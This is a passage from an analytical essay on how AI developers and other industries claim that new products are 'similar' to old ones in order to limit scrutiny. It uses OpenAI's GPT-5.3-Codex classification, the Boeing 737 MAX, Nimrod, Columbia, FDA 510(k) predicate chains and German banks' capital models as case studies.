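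Benchmark scores are one of the Code's measures of similarity, but they can be difficult to apply, as with GPT-5.3-Codex. It matched its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on one of OpenAI's three cybersecurity tests and scored 90 per cent against 87 on another. OpenAI treated the newer model as High after judging the older one not consistent enough to be High, although most people would call the two similar on those results. Whether such a pair counts as similar depends on which benchmarks the company compares and how large a difference it ignores. It may have to decide both before anyone outside the company sees the scores.

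### What the outside checks reach

The EU Code normally requires an independent external evaluation, but its exemption for similar models also covers this requirement. Whether an outsider examines the model therefore depends partly on the premise that it is similar.

California relies more on disclosure. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes California as trusting companies under SB 53 to design their own risk management while empowering government bodies to verify their claims. The report says the state still has to choose how much detail a framework should contain, and concludes that it needs to strengthen its evaluation capacity. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, which *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) describes as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

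The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the July hack fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules, and that the public learned of it because OpenAI chose to reveal it. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since announced an investigation. Calvin told the site that SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that failed, could have started the state toward mandatory audits.

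OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Its letter to the governor called for independent audits and shutdown controls, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a website by critics of the company. The critics object that OpenAI's own reforms remain voluntary.

An audit's usefulness depends on what the auditor may question. An auditor who checks whether OpenAI followed its framework would notice if the company had never assessed loss of control. To judge the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, the auditor would first have to decide what the table means, and might accept OpenAI's account of what it intended. The auditor would not object to the thresholds borrowed for smaller disasters, because OpenAI would have applied them as written.

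Collman, Rogero and Brewer make a broader version of this objection in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. They write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, and they reviewed five developers' frameworks from early 2025 or earlier. They argue that all five depend on the assumption that any risk the framework leaves out is low enough to ignore. Anthropic, for instance, promised to argue that it had overlooked no threat carrying substantial risk, but left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it did not yet understand the subject well enough. A company can follow its framework perfectly without ever testing whether the risks left out are low enough to ignore.

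Collman and colleagues use a simple technique that any reviewer could copy. They insert the words that a company left out, so that models which "pose" a severe risk become models which the company *assesses* to pose one. This reveals an assumption about how reliable the tests are. Their main remedy is more demanding, since they want companies to estimate the probability of the total risk, including risks that nobody has thought of. They accept that this number would be largely guesswork, but answer that critics can at least dispute a published guess and the company can revise it.

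One rule in the Frontier Governance Framework applies directly to assumptions. OpenAI must document why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". If the justification depended on the model lacking long-range autonomy, this rule would seem to require OpenAI to write that down, and an auditor could then check the condition against the model's behaviour. But OpenAI does not promise to publish the justification in full, and it consults outside experts on it "as available and appropriate".

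## What accident investigations show: the 737 MAX, Nimrod and Columbia

Outsiders rarely see the internal records that could settle a dispute like the one over OpenAI's safeguard rule. After a fatal accident, investigators often get to read such records and can compare what an organisation told its reviewers with what its employees told each other.

### A new function under an old name

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, traces how the aircraft won approval. The report followed an 18-month investigation that collected an estimated 600,000 pages of records.

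Boeing began developing the MAX in 2011 to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. It believed it had no time to design a new aircraft, so it put larger engines on its existing 737. Because the 737 sits low, Boeing had to mount them further forward and higher. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, when the nose points steeply up relative to the oncoming air. Engine thrust could then push the nose up further and risk a stall. In one test manoeuvre, the control column also failed to resist the pilot's pull as smoothly as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, requires.

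Boeing's remedy was software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. When the angle of attack became too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface at the tail, to push the nose down without a command from the pilot. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time. On both fatal flights that sensor read falsely high, and MCAS pushed the nose down four times on the Ethiopian flight and more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight.

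In May 2013 a group of Boeing employees met to discuss what to call MCAS. An entry in a company database read, "Every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost", because manuals and training would have to change. The entry included a suggestion to look into dropping the name MCAS and treating the software as a revision of Speed Trim, an existing system that also moved the stabiliser. An employee warned in an email summarising the meeting that emphasising MCAS as "a new function" could bring "greater certification and training impact". The group decided to keep using the name inside the company and to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim.

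They also agreed to ask an authorised representative whether this was acceptable. Authorised representatives are Boeing employees who do certification work for the FAA and are supposed to put the interests of the FAA and the public ahead of Boeing's. The representative saw the plan and the reason for it, and agreed.

The training impact mattered because Boeing was selling the MAX as an aircraft that existing 737 pilots could fly without simulator training. In December 2011 it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if the airline's pilots could not switch freely between the two models. The committee calculated that a simulator requirement would have cost Boeing nearly $400 million under this contract, including payments for aircraft Southwest had only an option to buy. This was part of C, the theory's term for the cost of declaring something new. The programme's two most senior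 managers said they were largely unaware of the contract, so it is better evidence of the pressure on the programme than of what the people at the 2013 meeting were thinking.

Boeing's description was technically accurate, since MCAS is part of the Speed Trim system. But a panel of aviation authorities that reviewed the certification found that MCAS used the stabiliser for a new purpose, to change how the control column felt to the pilot. An earlier MCAS that Boeing had used on a military tanker had at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and stopped when the pilot pulled back on the stick. The panel thought these differences were large enough that Boeing should have presented the MAX version as new.

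Boeing told the committee in September 2020 that it had never hidden MCAS. It said its employees had identified the system by name to the FAA, foreign regulators and customers over many years, and had called it "new". Boeing also said the 2013 meeting ended with a decision to keep the name. The committee agrees that Boeing gave the FAA information about MCAS and sometimes called it new, but replies that the employees were discussing how to present the system, and that their manager and the authorised representative seem to have approved the whole plan, including the wording for outsiders.

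Both accounts can be true, because the FAA received the information in fragments, spread across groups that did not work together. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that Boeing's early briefings presented MCAS as a modification to Speed Trim that would activate only under limited conditions. MCAS therefore received no detailed review. None of the certification's 88 issue papers, which examine particular features of an aircraft, was specifically about MCAS. The panel believed that such a paper would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise and lower the nose.

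In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign that let MCAS work at lower speeds and move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6. A few hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual, because it operated "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". That description fit the old design better than the new one. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether the pilot did. Prosecutors later charged the pilot with fraud, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. Boeing says it told regulators about the wider operating range many times and that FAA staff saw it in flight tests, but the panel found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans or some of the safety documents to include it.

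### Four seconds or ten

A less noticeable assumption may have mattered more than the name. Boeing assumed that if MCAS activated by mistake, pilots would take it for a runaway stabiliser, a familiar fault in which a motor drives the stabiliser towards its limit. In its guidance, the FAA assumes that pilots will recognise that fault and complete the procedure for it within four seconds, and Boeing used the same figure for MCAS.

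This is closer to an undeclared new assumption than the name is. Boeing's rating of the danger depended on pilots responding quickly, but the guidance on response time was about a runaway stabiliser. A faulty sensor that sets off MCAS also sets off a confusing series of other warnings, and the National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had not evaluated their combined effect on pilots. The panel also could find no studies to support the accepted response time.

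Boeing had evidence against the premise from the start. In November 2012, two of its test pilots faced an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator. One, helped by teamwork, reacted in about four seconds, but the other took more than ten and found the result "catastrophic". An engineer then asked the pilots whether training and knowledge of MCAS would make responses quick enough, or whether Boeing should "step up to catastrophic" in its hazard rating because some pilots would be too slow. Boeing kept the rating below the level that would have required a second sensor. In 2016 it deleted MCAS from the manual, which took away the knowledge that the engineer had made a condition of the lower rating.

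A single slow reaction in a simulator can't show how often airline pilots would be slow, but ignoring it in a safety assessment calls for an explanation. Six versions of an internal Boeing document repeated the ten-second result between 2015 and 2018. At least four authorised representatives handled or received copies, but the committee found no sign that anyone told the FAA. No rule specifically required the representatives to do so, and Congress has since tried to close that gap. Both of the programme's senior managers said they had not known about the result.

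Other employees came close to identifying the fatal fault. In December 2015 an authorised representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test pilot had found MCAS working against him, an engineer asked what would happen with a faulty reading, and a colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. Those at a meeting that month decided against a redesign. Boeing later explained that its experts and pilots had judged that crews could manage repeated activations with well-understood techniques. It had recorded their reasoning in an email but not in the formal certification documents, so an FAA reviewer who read all of those documents would not have learned of the debate.

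By November 2016 the FAA had also delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing. It at first kept the right to approve two safety analyses that dealt with MCAS, but delegated those approvals too in the last few months before it certified the aircraft in March 2017.

After the Lion Air crash, an FAA draft review found gaps in what Boeing had told the agency but no "noncompliances". Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, said the manuals had omitted MCAS because pilots needed training material for flying the aircraft, not details of its systems. The chief project engineer said certification itself had determined that the aircraft was safe. The committee argues instead that the rules are inadequate if an aircraft can comply with them and still crash twice in five months. In January 2020 Boeing recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots.

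### Thirty years of safe flying

The people involved in the Nimrod safety case widely shared its main premise, so nobody had to devise a strategy for it. Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, and all 14 people on board died. According to the web article *Nimrod Review*, the fire started when fuel escaped during mid-air refuelling and ignited on an exposed part of a duct.

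The Nimrod already had a safety case. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team had drawn it up, with QinetiQ as adviser. The work took nearly four years, until March 2005, and cost more than £400,000, according to the government-commissioned inquiry quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. That inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident.

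Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reproduces a passage in which Haddon-Cave blames a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. For people who assumed this, the safety case could only confirm what they already believed, and preparing it became a matter of filling in forms.

Thirty years of flying is good evidence about faults that happen often, but much weaker evidence about a fire that starts only when leaking fuel reaches one exposed part of a duct. Some of the Nimrod's design flaws had also been in service for much less than 30 years. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*, a consultancy's summary of the review, traces the flaws to 1969, 1979 and 1989, and adds that earlier incidents should have served as a warning.

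The safety case listed hazards, each of which was supposed to stay open until somebody had assessed it and dealt with the risk. Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had left many open, including the one that covered the duct, and had deliberately not told its customer how many when it handed over the work. The ministry's team later resolved the duct hazard only on paper, by classing the risk of a fire there as tolerable on grounds he considered plainly inadequate.

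### How foam became familiar

The insulating foam on the space shuttle's external fuel tank was not supposed to come off. On 16 January 2003, 81.7 seconds after Columbia's launch, a piece broke away from the left bipod ramp, near one of the points where the tank attached to the shuttle. It struck the left wing and, according to the executive summary published by Spaceflight Now, breached the heat protection on the leading edge. Columbia broke up on its return, killing all seven astronauts.

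The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) recounts that NASA's original design rules barred the external tank from shedding debris that could endanger the shuttle. On Columbia's first flight, in 1981, debris did so much damage that more than 300 heat-protection tiles had to be replaced. Engineers said they would have had difficulty clearing the launch if they had known this would happen. But the shuttle landed safely on that flight and on later ones.

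NASA normally recorded serious foam losses as in-flight anomalies. Before the next launch, a named part of the organisation had to resolve each anomaly or prove that it did not threaten the vehicle or crew. In 1983, after the first known loss from the ramp, managers closed the anomaly because workers had repaired the tiles, although nobody had fixed the cause. After another loss in 1992, one office called the damage an "accepted risk", while the tank's managers said it was not a safety issue. By 1993 NASA was calling foam damage "in-family".

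NASA defined an "in-family" problem as one it had experienced, analysed and understood. It had experienced foam loss, but the board found that NASA had not done a thorough engineering analysis and that tests after the accident ruled out mechanisms NASA had considered a main cause. An "accepted risk" also had to involve circumstances that were unlikely to recur, yet debris had damaged the shuttle on every flight. Both labels therefore contained premises that nobody had established, much as "similar" does in the invented company's argument.

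The labels did sometimes lead to more scrutiny. Columbia came back from a flight launched in November 1997 with 308 marks from debris, enough for NASA to call the damage "out-of-family". NASA tested remedies over the next nine flights and closed the anomaly once foam loss had fallen to an "acceptable level", which the board points out was the level of earlier flights. Because this kind of novelty trigger responds to sudden increases, it can't detect a danger that has been there all along.

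The most important relabelling came three months before Columbia's last launch. In October 2002, a piece of foam about 12 inches long came off the same ramp during a flight of another shuttle, Atlantis, and damaged a booster rocket. NASA's photo analysts recommended recording it as an in-flight anomaly, but managers declined, for the first time after a known loss from this ramp. Instead, they gave the tank's managers an "action" to find the cause, and the deadline later slipped until after Columbia's flight. Programme rules did not require Columbia's pre-launch review to discuss open actions, and the review's documents contain no discussion of the foam.

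At the review for the flight before Columbia's, the manager in charge of the tank presented a slide declaring it "safe to fly with no new concerns (and no added risk)". He wrongly said that the ramp's design had not changed, and added that foam had not caused dangerous damage in 112 flights, three of which had known losses from the ramp. NASA's safety office estimated a 99 per cent probability that the ramp would not shed foam again. The board later counted seven foam losses from the ramp in the 72 flights with good enough pictures, or about 10 per cent.

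Three safe landings after a ramp loss are weak evidence that such a loss is harmless. Suppose each loss had a one in ten chance of destroying the shuttle. All three flights would still land safely 73 per cent of the time. If the losses were harmless, all three would land safely every time, so Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure of evidential support gives (1 − 0.73) / (1 + 0.73), or about 0.16.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, called this kind of process the normalisation of deviance. People come to accept events that are not supposed to happen, without anyone deciding to lower the standard. After each safe flight, engineers include the latest deviation in the experience they use to judge the next one. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the Challenger commission, objected to the same reasoning about the rubber seals in the booster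 rockets, which had eroded on earlier flights. He wrote that the erosion was "a clue that something was wrong", not evidence of safety. At the same inquiry, the shuttle's programme manager cited NASA's handling of foam as an example of good risk management.

The board also describes pressure to launch part of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004. Managers received a screen saver that counted down to the date. Members of NASA's upper management denied any undue pressure, but many workers said they felt it, and the board thought the evidence supported the workers.

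### What the documents say about intent

Boeing's is the only case in which employees wrote down a plan to avoid calling something new, along with the reason. The committee calls the intent of that plan clear, but finds it difficult to know whether the deleted references and the unshared test result reflect deliberate deception or poor judgement. The people at the 2013 meeting were not senior officials, and the version of MCAS they discussed was much weaker than the one that flew. They may have sincerely thought it was a minor addition and still preferred that regulators not dwell on it.

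People seem to have sincerely believed that the Nimrod was safe. The concealment Haddon-Cave alleges was about how much work remained unfinished. He called the making of the safety case a story of "incompetence, complacency and cynicism", and only cynicism suggests that people knew something was wrong.

The Columbia managers appear to have believed their own argument, and they presented it openly to colleagues. The board's harshest phrase, "sleight-of-hand", describes the 99 per cent estimate. That estimate left out three known losses and treated the right-hand ramp as just as likely to shed foam as the left-hand one, though no one had ever seen it do so. These choices are suspicious, but motivated reasoning could produce them without any wish to deceive.

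These differences affect what a reviewer should ask for. Someone with access to Boeing's emails in 2013 could have found the plan. At NASA, someone with the same access would probably have found many people who agreed that foam was a maintenance problem. A reviewer there would have done better to ask for the analysis that justified calling it "in-family".

### The trouble with learning from crashes

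Accident investigators know the outcome before they begin. The 2015 question about a single sensor now seems "remarkably prophetic", as the committee calls it, but it was one of many that engineers asked about a complicated aircraft, and most of the others presumably concerned things that never went wrong. Hindsight may also have contributed to Haddon-Cave's confidence that a better safety case would have saved the Nimrod, since he knew which hazard to look for.

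Accidents are also a poor sample. If manufacturers presented 1,000 changes as routine and three ended in disaster, investigators would examine those three and might find a mislabelled premise in each. They would find the same thing whether only those three changes were mislabelled or 500 were, but in the second case mislabelling would rarely be fatal. The Columbia board reduced this problem by having NASA review pictures of flights that had landed safely, which revealed two ramp losses that NASA had missed. A comparable study of the 737 would have to include the features that Boeing described as additions to existing systems and that have never caused trouble.

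An investigation also cannot prove that declaring the premise would have prevented the accident. Another contested feature of the MAX, a rudder cable that debris from a broken engine could damage, did get an issue paper. At least six FAA specialists refused to accept the proposed method for showing that the design complied with the rules. In January 2017 a panel of experts concluded that the design fell below the minimum level of safety, and an oversight board agreed. FAA managers approved it anyway, against the advice of at least 18 of the agency's officials.

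## What statistics on regulatory filings show

Researchers have used regulators' archives to study how often companies present something new as little different from what came before. Unlike accident investigations, which cover only cases that ended badly, these archives also contain filings for thousands of products that never caused trouble. The most useful ones belong to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, and to banking supervisors.

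### Equivalent to what?

A company that wants to sell a new medical device in the United States can usually use a procedure called 510(k), in which it shows that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the *predicate*, instead of proving from scratch that it is safe and effective. According to *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States*, this means showing that the new device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate. The two devices must have the same intended use, and any differences in technology must not raise different questions about safety or effectiveness. A device of low or moderate risk that has no predicate goes through the De Novo route. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, for which the maker must supply its own evidence of safety and effectiveness.

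*Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, a case study of a surgical robot, notes that equivalence shows only that a device adds no new hazards and works at least as well as its predicate, so if the predicate is dangerous, the new device may be too. The study also attributes the problem to the lack of a clear official definition of "intended use", which has let companies interpret the term broadly and FDA reviewers apply it inconsistently.

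A 510(k) filing normally names its predicate, so a reader can examine any single comparison. But over a series of comparisons, losses too small to detect individually can add up. Suppose the first device in a line detects 95 per cent of fractures, and each maker compares its device only with the previous one, in a study too small to reveal a drop of two percentage points. If each device is two points worse than the last, the sixth will detect only 85 per cent, even though every filing was accurate. No reviewer has to check that the sixth device is as good as the first, because no filing includes that claim.

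*Left to Their Own Devices* documents a short chain that moved a long way:

1. In 1995 the FDA cleared the Remedi HS system, which tests for illicit drugs.
2. In 2005 it cleared the BioPlex 2200 software as equivalent to Remedi. BioPlex helps to diagnose autoimmune disorders by matching a patient's results to a database of other patients' sera.
3. In 2008 it cleared the Pathwork Tissue of Origin Test as equivalent to BioPlex. Pathwork compares gene activity in a tumour of unknown origin with the patterns of 15 common tumours.

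All three use a computer program to compare a sample with a database, and that similarity was enough to link a drug test to a cancer test. Critics call this drift "predicate creep". The link to the drug test was no reason to think the cancer test worked well, though it doesn't show that the cancer test worked badly.

Many metal-on-metal hip implants reached the US market as equivalents of earlier hips. *Descriptive analysis of postmarket surveillance data for hip implants* estimates that failing implants may have exposed thousands of patients worldwide to high levels of toxic metals. Chromium and cobalt ions damaged muscle and bone, and some patients needed further surgery or suffered long-term disability. Australian health authorities identified the problem after the implants were already in use.

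Surgical mesh has a similar history. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* reports that every mesh on the US market got there through 510(k), and that in the vast majority of cases nobody had adequately assessed the predicates for safety and effectiveness. It acknowledges that poor surgical technique may explain some of the injuries. The hip and mesh cases show that a flaw can pass down a chain of devices judged equivalent, but not how often this happens.

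### The ancestors of medical AI

Device regulators have relied on similarity for decades, on a far larger scale than the EU's Code of Practice does for AI models, and they now apply the same rule to AI devices. *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI* (Kim, 2026) counts more than 1,200 AI devices on the US market, 96 per cent of them cleared through the 510(k) pathway. The FDA authorised 18 AI devices in 2016 and 235 in 2024.

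Muehlematter and colleagues (2023), in *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices*, traced the ancestry of AI devices that the FDA cleared between 2019 and 2021. More than a third descended in the first generation from devices without AI. The task that the AI performed often changed along the chain, especially in radiology. They considered these changes a safety concern, but found that only a few recalls might have affected the AI components.

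The pattern had hardly changed by 2024. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) examined 168 devices from that year. Its counts imply that, of the 155 devices with an identifiable main predicate, 53 (34 per cent) had one without AI. The median predicate had been on the market for 2.2 years. At that pace, a line of devices would pass through five generations in eleven years.

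Both parts of that count are uncertain. Almarie and colleagues took their devices from the FDA's public list in May 2025, and Kim's higher figure for 2024 suggests the agency later added more. They also treated a predicate as AI only if it was on the list, which the FDA compiles mainly by looking for AI-related terms in public summaries. An older device that used AI without mentioning it would be counted as non-AI, so the true share could be lower.

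A predicate that does a different task may matter more than one that lacks AI. Youssef, Fronk and colleagues (2024) mapped the full ancestry of 98 radiology programs that help doctors find, diagnose or prioritise disease in *Beyond the Black Box*. One chain runs from QuantX, which looks for breast lesions, through Koios DS, another breast program, to EchoGo Pro, which looks for coronary artery disease. In another, the maker of a program that detects a collapsed lung claimed equivalence to BoneView, which detects broken bones.

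How common such jumps are depends on what counts as the same task. Youssef and colleagues found mismatches only among the 25 programs that help diagnose disease, and reported none among the 67 that sort urgent scans to the top of a radiologist's list. Those 67 all descend from the stroke program Viz.AI, but only 31 of them are for brain scans. The other 36 match Viz.AI if the task is "triage", but most of them don't if the task is recognising a particular disease. The invented company's claim that model B is "similar" to model A has the same weakness. Youssef and colleagues accept that the mismatched devices may well meet the FDA's definition of equivalence, but they object that the definition allows too much.

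Kim's more basic objection is that a machine-learned model is a set of statistical relationships, and a regulator learns almost nothing about it from its equivalence to an older device. He cites the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose makers reused software from an earlier machine without fully checking whether it suited the new one, and patients died. Kim would move medical AI to the FDA's drug centre or to a new centre of its own.

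He also describes 510(k) as a route designed to eliminate safety and efficacy testing, which is too strong for AI. In April 2026 the FDA rejected a petition that would have excused makers of certain radiology AI from further 510(k) filings once they had one clearance, subject to conditions such as monitoring after sale. The petition made a carry-over claim about companies, that a maker who had developed one program properly would develop the next one properly. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports that the agency looked at every clearance under one product code over several years. The FDA had put all of those submissions on hold at some point, in each case partly because of deficiencies in performance tests or results, and many of the makers already had an earlier authorisation.

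This is evidence that a first clearance doesn't guarantee a sound second filing, but the agency chose the product code, and a hold may mean only that reviewers wanted more data. The evidence also shows that reviewers question the tests in a filing that claims equivalence.

### Recalls, and the case for equivalence

*Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration* found that, from 2008 to 2017, a device with full approval was 2.7 times as likely to be recalled at any given time as one given 510(k) clearance on the basis of equivalence, and 7.3 times as likely to undergo a recall of the most serious class. After nine years, the estimated probability of any recall was 32 per cent for fully approved devices and 12.6 per cent for 510(k) devices. The opposite pattern might be expected if equivalence let many unsafe devices through.

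These are correlations, and they are confounded by device risk because the FDA requires full approval for the riskiest devices. A faulty heart valve is more dangerous than a faulty bandage, whichever route it took. Comparing routes also doesn't show whether a distant or defective predicate makes a recall more likely. Testing that would require comparing devices of the same type and age that have different predicates. Even then, the results could be confounded, because companies with weaker products might have chosen more convenient predicates.

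One estimate cited in the surgical robot study is that 4.3 per cent of devices name a predicate that has itself been recalled. This can be harmless, because the new device may not share the fault that led to the recall. But a recall is easy to check for, and it gives a reviewer a good reason to ask whether the new device has the same fault.

Low recall rates support the view that most equivalence claims are reasonable. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices Cleared Through the FDA 510(k) Pathway* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) reports that makers had recalled 197 of 3,194 such devices, or 6.2 per cent, and only 11 for the most serious class of problem. Running a new trial for every slightly altered catheter would be expensive and would teach doctors little.

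Claiming equivalence also saves time. In the 2024 sample, AI devices took a median of 151 days to get through 510(k) and 372 days through De Novo. De Novo devices are more novel and probably need more review anyway, which explains some of the difference. By Kim's count, the FDA handles about 750 clearances a quarter through 510(k) and only 10 through De Novo. Sending even a tenth of the 510(k) devices to De Novo would multiply that route's caseload by more than eight.

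Delay can harm patients too. Harrison.ai, the company behind the rejected petition, argues in *Closing the AI innovation gap* that the United States may be short of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033, while AI assists with only about 1 per cent of diagnostic radiology tasks there. The company would benefit from lighter review, but so would a hospital short of radiologists if it got a sound program a year earlier.

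Recall rates are probably a better guide to the safety of catheters than of diagnostic software. A broken catheter is visible, but the FDA pointed out in its reply to the petition that doctors often need a biopsy to tell that a program has flagged a harmless spot on a mammogram. A small number of AI recalls could therefore mean either that the programs are safe or that nobody has traced errors back to them.

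### Declaring changes in advance

The FDA suggested that makers use a *predetermined change control plan* instead of an exemption. In its original filing, the maker lists the changes it expects to make. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes later without a new filing. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* gives three required parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for making them with acceptance criteria fixed beforehand, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

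This corresponds to the fast track in the earlier inequality, because it makes a change easier to declare. It also produces the best evidence of honest extension, a written standard that the author set before knowing what it would allow. An early example is Fibresolve, an AI program that helps diagnose a scarring lung disease. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how Fibresolve's makers retrained it under such a plan. The new version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original, on patients whose data were not used in the retraining. The makers also had to check that it did no worse in particular groups of patients. If the invented company had agreed to a plan like this, it could not have released model B based on model A's result.

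Few makers use these plans yet. Almarie and colleagues found them in 28 of the 168 summaries from 2024, or 17 per cent. American makers included one in 24 per cent of their filings and foreign makers in 11 per cent. The plans were new, so low uptake may reflect unfamiliarity more than reluctance. The figures don't show whether devices with a plan are safer, and any difference in safety could arise because companies that volunteer for a plan are more careful to begin with.

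A plan covers only the changes its developer foresaw. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications*, which discusses an EU proposal to adopt such plans, warns that makers of innovative AI often can't anticipate their changes at the time of filing. Developers of general-purpose models would find this even harder, since their models may gain abilities that nobody planned. The acceptance criteria can also contain an untested premise. If the original sensitivity targets were wrong, every later version can meet them and still have the same flaw.

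### One product, two descriptions

A company might tell the FDA that its product is the same as an older one but tell the patent office that it is new. Two US senators complained about this in September 2021, and in July 2022 the patent office published *Duties of Disclosure and Reasonable Inquiry During Examination, Reexamination, and Reissue* (USPTO, 2022). According to the notice, anyone with a duty to disclose information to the patent office should make sure that statements made to it are consistent with those made to other agencies about the same invention. Applicants must disclose any information that contradicts their arguments for a patent, and examiners may require a company to provide what it told the FDA.

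In its notice, the patent office calls it inappropriate for a company to keep its patent lawyers from learning what its FDA lawyers have said so that neither group knowingly contradicts the other. Boeing's plan to describe MCAS one way inside the company and another way outside would have been easier to spot if someone had been required to compare the two descriptions.

If a court finds that an applicant deliberately deceived the patent office about one claim, the whole patent can become unenforceable. In *Belcher v. Hospira*, an appeals court upheld such a finding because the company's chief science officer had withheld FDA submissions that conflicted with its arguments for the patent. In *Bruno v. Acorn*, the same court inferred intent to deceive because an official who worked on both filings had disclosed an earlier product to the FDA but not to the patent office. The FDA filing was evidence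 that the author knew about the omitted information, which a single document seldom provides.

Some contradictions are only apparent. A tablet with a new coating can have the same effect on patients as the old tablet and still contain a patentable invention, because the two agencies ask different questions. Chun (2022), in *Get Your Story Straight*, objects that the notice goes far beyond requiring candour. Reviewing every exchange with every agency takes lawyers' time, and cautious applicants may send examiners large numbers of irrelevant documents.

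The notice also protects patents more directly than patients, because it requires companies to tell the patent office what they told the FDA but not to tell the FDA what they told the patent office. An FDA reviewer who wants to know whether a company has called its "equivalent" device a breakthrough elsewhere has to look for the patent application.

*Marketing and US Food and Drug Administration Clearance of Artificial Intelligence* (Clark, Kim and Aphinyanaphongs, 2023) compared 119 clearance summaries with the devices' marketing. In 12.6 per cent of cases, the company advertised AI capabilities that its clearance did not reflect, and another 6.7 per cent were debatable. The comparison doesn't show whether those companies understated the AI to the regulator or overstated it to customers.

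### When banks estimate their own risk

Device filings rarely show whether a company's assumption was false. Banks provide better evidence, because they report their risks as numbers that can soon be checked against what happens. A bank has to fund part of its lending with shareholders' money, called capital, so that it can absorb losses. Under the international Basel II rules, which took effect in Germany in 2007, large banks could use their own models to calculate how much capital each loan required, once the supervisor had approved them. The crucial input is the bank's estimate of the probability that the borrower will default within a year, and a lower estimate reduces the capital the bank needs.

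Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied the 45 German banks that adopted this approach. The supervisor approved the models one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years each bank had some loans whose capital requirement depended on its own estimates and others still under the old fixed rules. For both kinds of loan, the banks estimated the probability that the borrower would default in the coming year. Behn and colleagues could therefore find firms that had borrowed from two banks, where both banks estimated the same probability but only one bank's estimate affected its capital requirement.

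Where the estimate affected capital, it was 22 to 29 per cent lower. Loans under the banks' own models also defaulted more often than the banks had predicted in every year from 2008 to 2012, while predictions for the other loans were about right or slightly too gloomy. The gap was widest for the loans that banks rated safest:

| Default probability reported by the bank | Actual defaults as a multiple of the estimate | Capital required per €100 of unsecured loan | Capital required at actual default rates |
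| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 0.1% | About 9 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1 to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4 to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

Banks gain most from underestimates at the top of the table, where a small reduction in the estimate saves a lot of capital. Using actual default rates, Behn and colleagues calculate that the banks would have had to hold another €34.7 billion in capital against the unsecured part of these loans, an increase of 76 per cent.

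The study is much better evidence of causation than the device studies are. It compares estimates for the same firm in the same year, so the result can't be explained by one group of borrowers being riskier, and a further check removed differences between banks. The order in which portfolios moved to the new rules was not random, but banks had to start with their best-tested models, which should have made those estimates more accurate. Among loans already under the new rules, banks that were shorter of capital also gave lower estimates for the same firm.

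Whether the banks knew is less certain. They charged higher interest on the loans they reported as safer, even to the same firm, which suggests that somebody in the bank recognised the risk. But Behn and colleagues had to infer interest rates from other data and could do so for only a small part of the sample. They found that banks did not cut their estimates for existing customers when a loan moved to the new rules. The bias was larger in loans issued after the reform than in those issued just before it. Behn and colleagues suggest that the new incentives may have made banks less willing to record unfavourable impressions that don't appear in a firm's accounts. They stress that their paper is not about outright fraud.

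That fits motivated reasoning at least as well as deliberate concealment. A loan officer who leaves out a vague worry about a firm's management has broken no rule, and the approved model then produces a precise number that doesn't reflect the worry. The supervisor had examined the model, but the new assumption was that people would still enter the same information once capital depended on the result.

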